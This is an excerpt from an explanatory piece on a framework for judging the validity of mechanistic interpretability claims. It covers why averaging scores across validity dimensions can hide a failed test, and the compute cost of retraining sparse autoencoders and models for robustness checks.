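Averaging scores across dimensions can hide a failed test. An artifact that scores 0.9 on four dimensions and 0.1 on the fifth averages 0.74, the same as one that scores 0.74 on all five. If the 0.1 is for causal validity, only the second artifact is a reasonable basis for changing the model.

Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* rule out a single number, and the framework treats a claim as only as strong as its weakest dimension. People choosing between methods may object that two lists of 27 ratings are hard to compare. The five tiers are a compromise, but they also lose information, because "causally suggestive" could describe the indirect object circuit or a claim with far less evidence.

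The weakest dimension may also be irrelevant to the intended use. Poor causal validity matters a great deal for a steering vector but much less for a probe that only raises alarms. A summary is therefore most useful alongside the full results, a list of failed and missing tests, and a statement of the intended use.

### The cost of retraining

Barez and colleagues concede that testing all five dimensions could require too many resources to be practical in large studies. The copying experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues took roughly ten GPU-hours per circuit, on models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. At that rate, 100 resamples for one circuit would take about 1,000 GPU-hours. Training several SAEs for a large model, or several copies of the model itself, would take far more compute.

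However, most of the tests require no retraining. Controls, changed inputs and interventions need only ordinary runs of the model, and many artifacts will fail one of these first. In Asiaee's experiments, the betting method needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs than the simpler method.

Analysts can also avoid some retraining by making narrower claims. A company monitoring one deployed model does not need to know whether another training run would have produced the same mechanism. But it must still train more than one SAE if its claim depends on a feature not being just a product of the SAE's random seed. Claiming that a mechanism is general requires separately trained models, which already exist for small open families such as Pythia. Researchers studying the largest models will usually have to leave that claim out.
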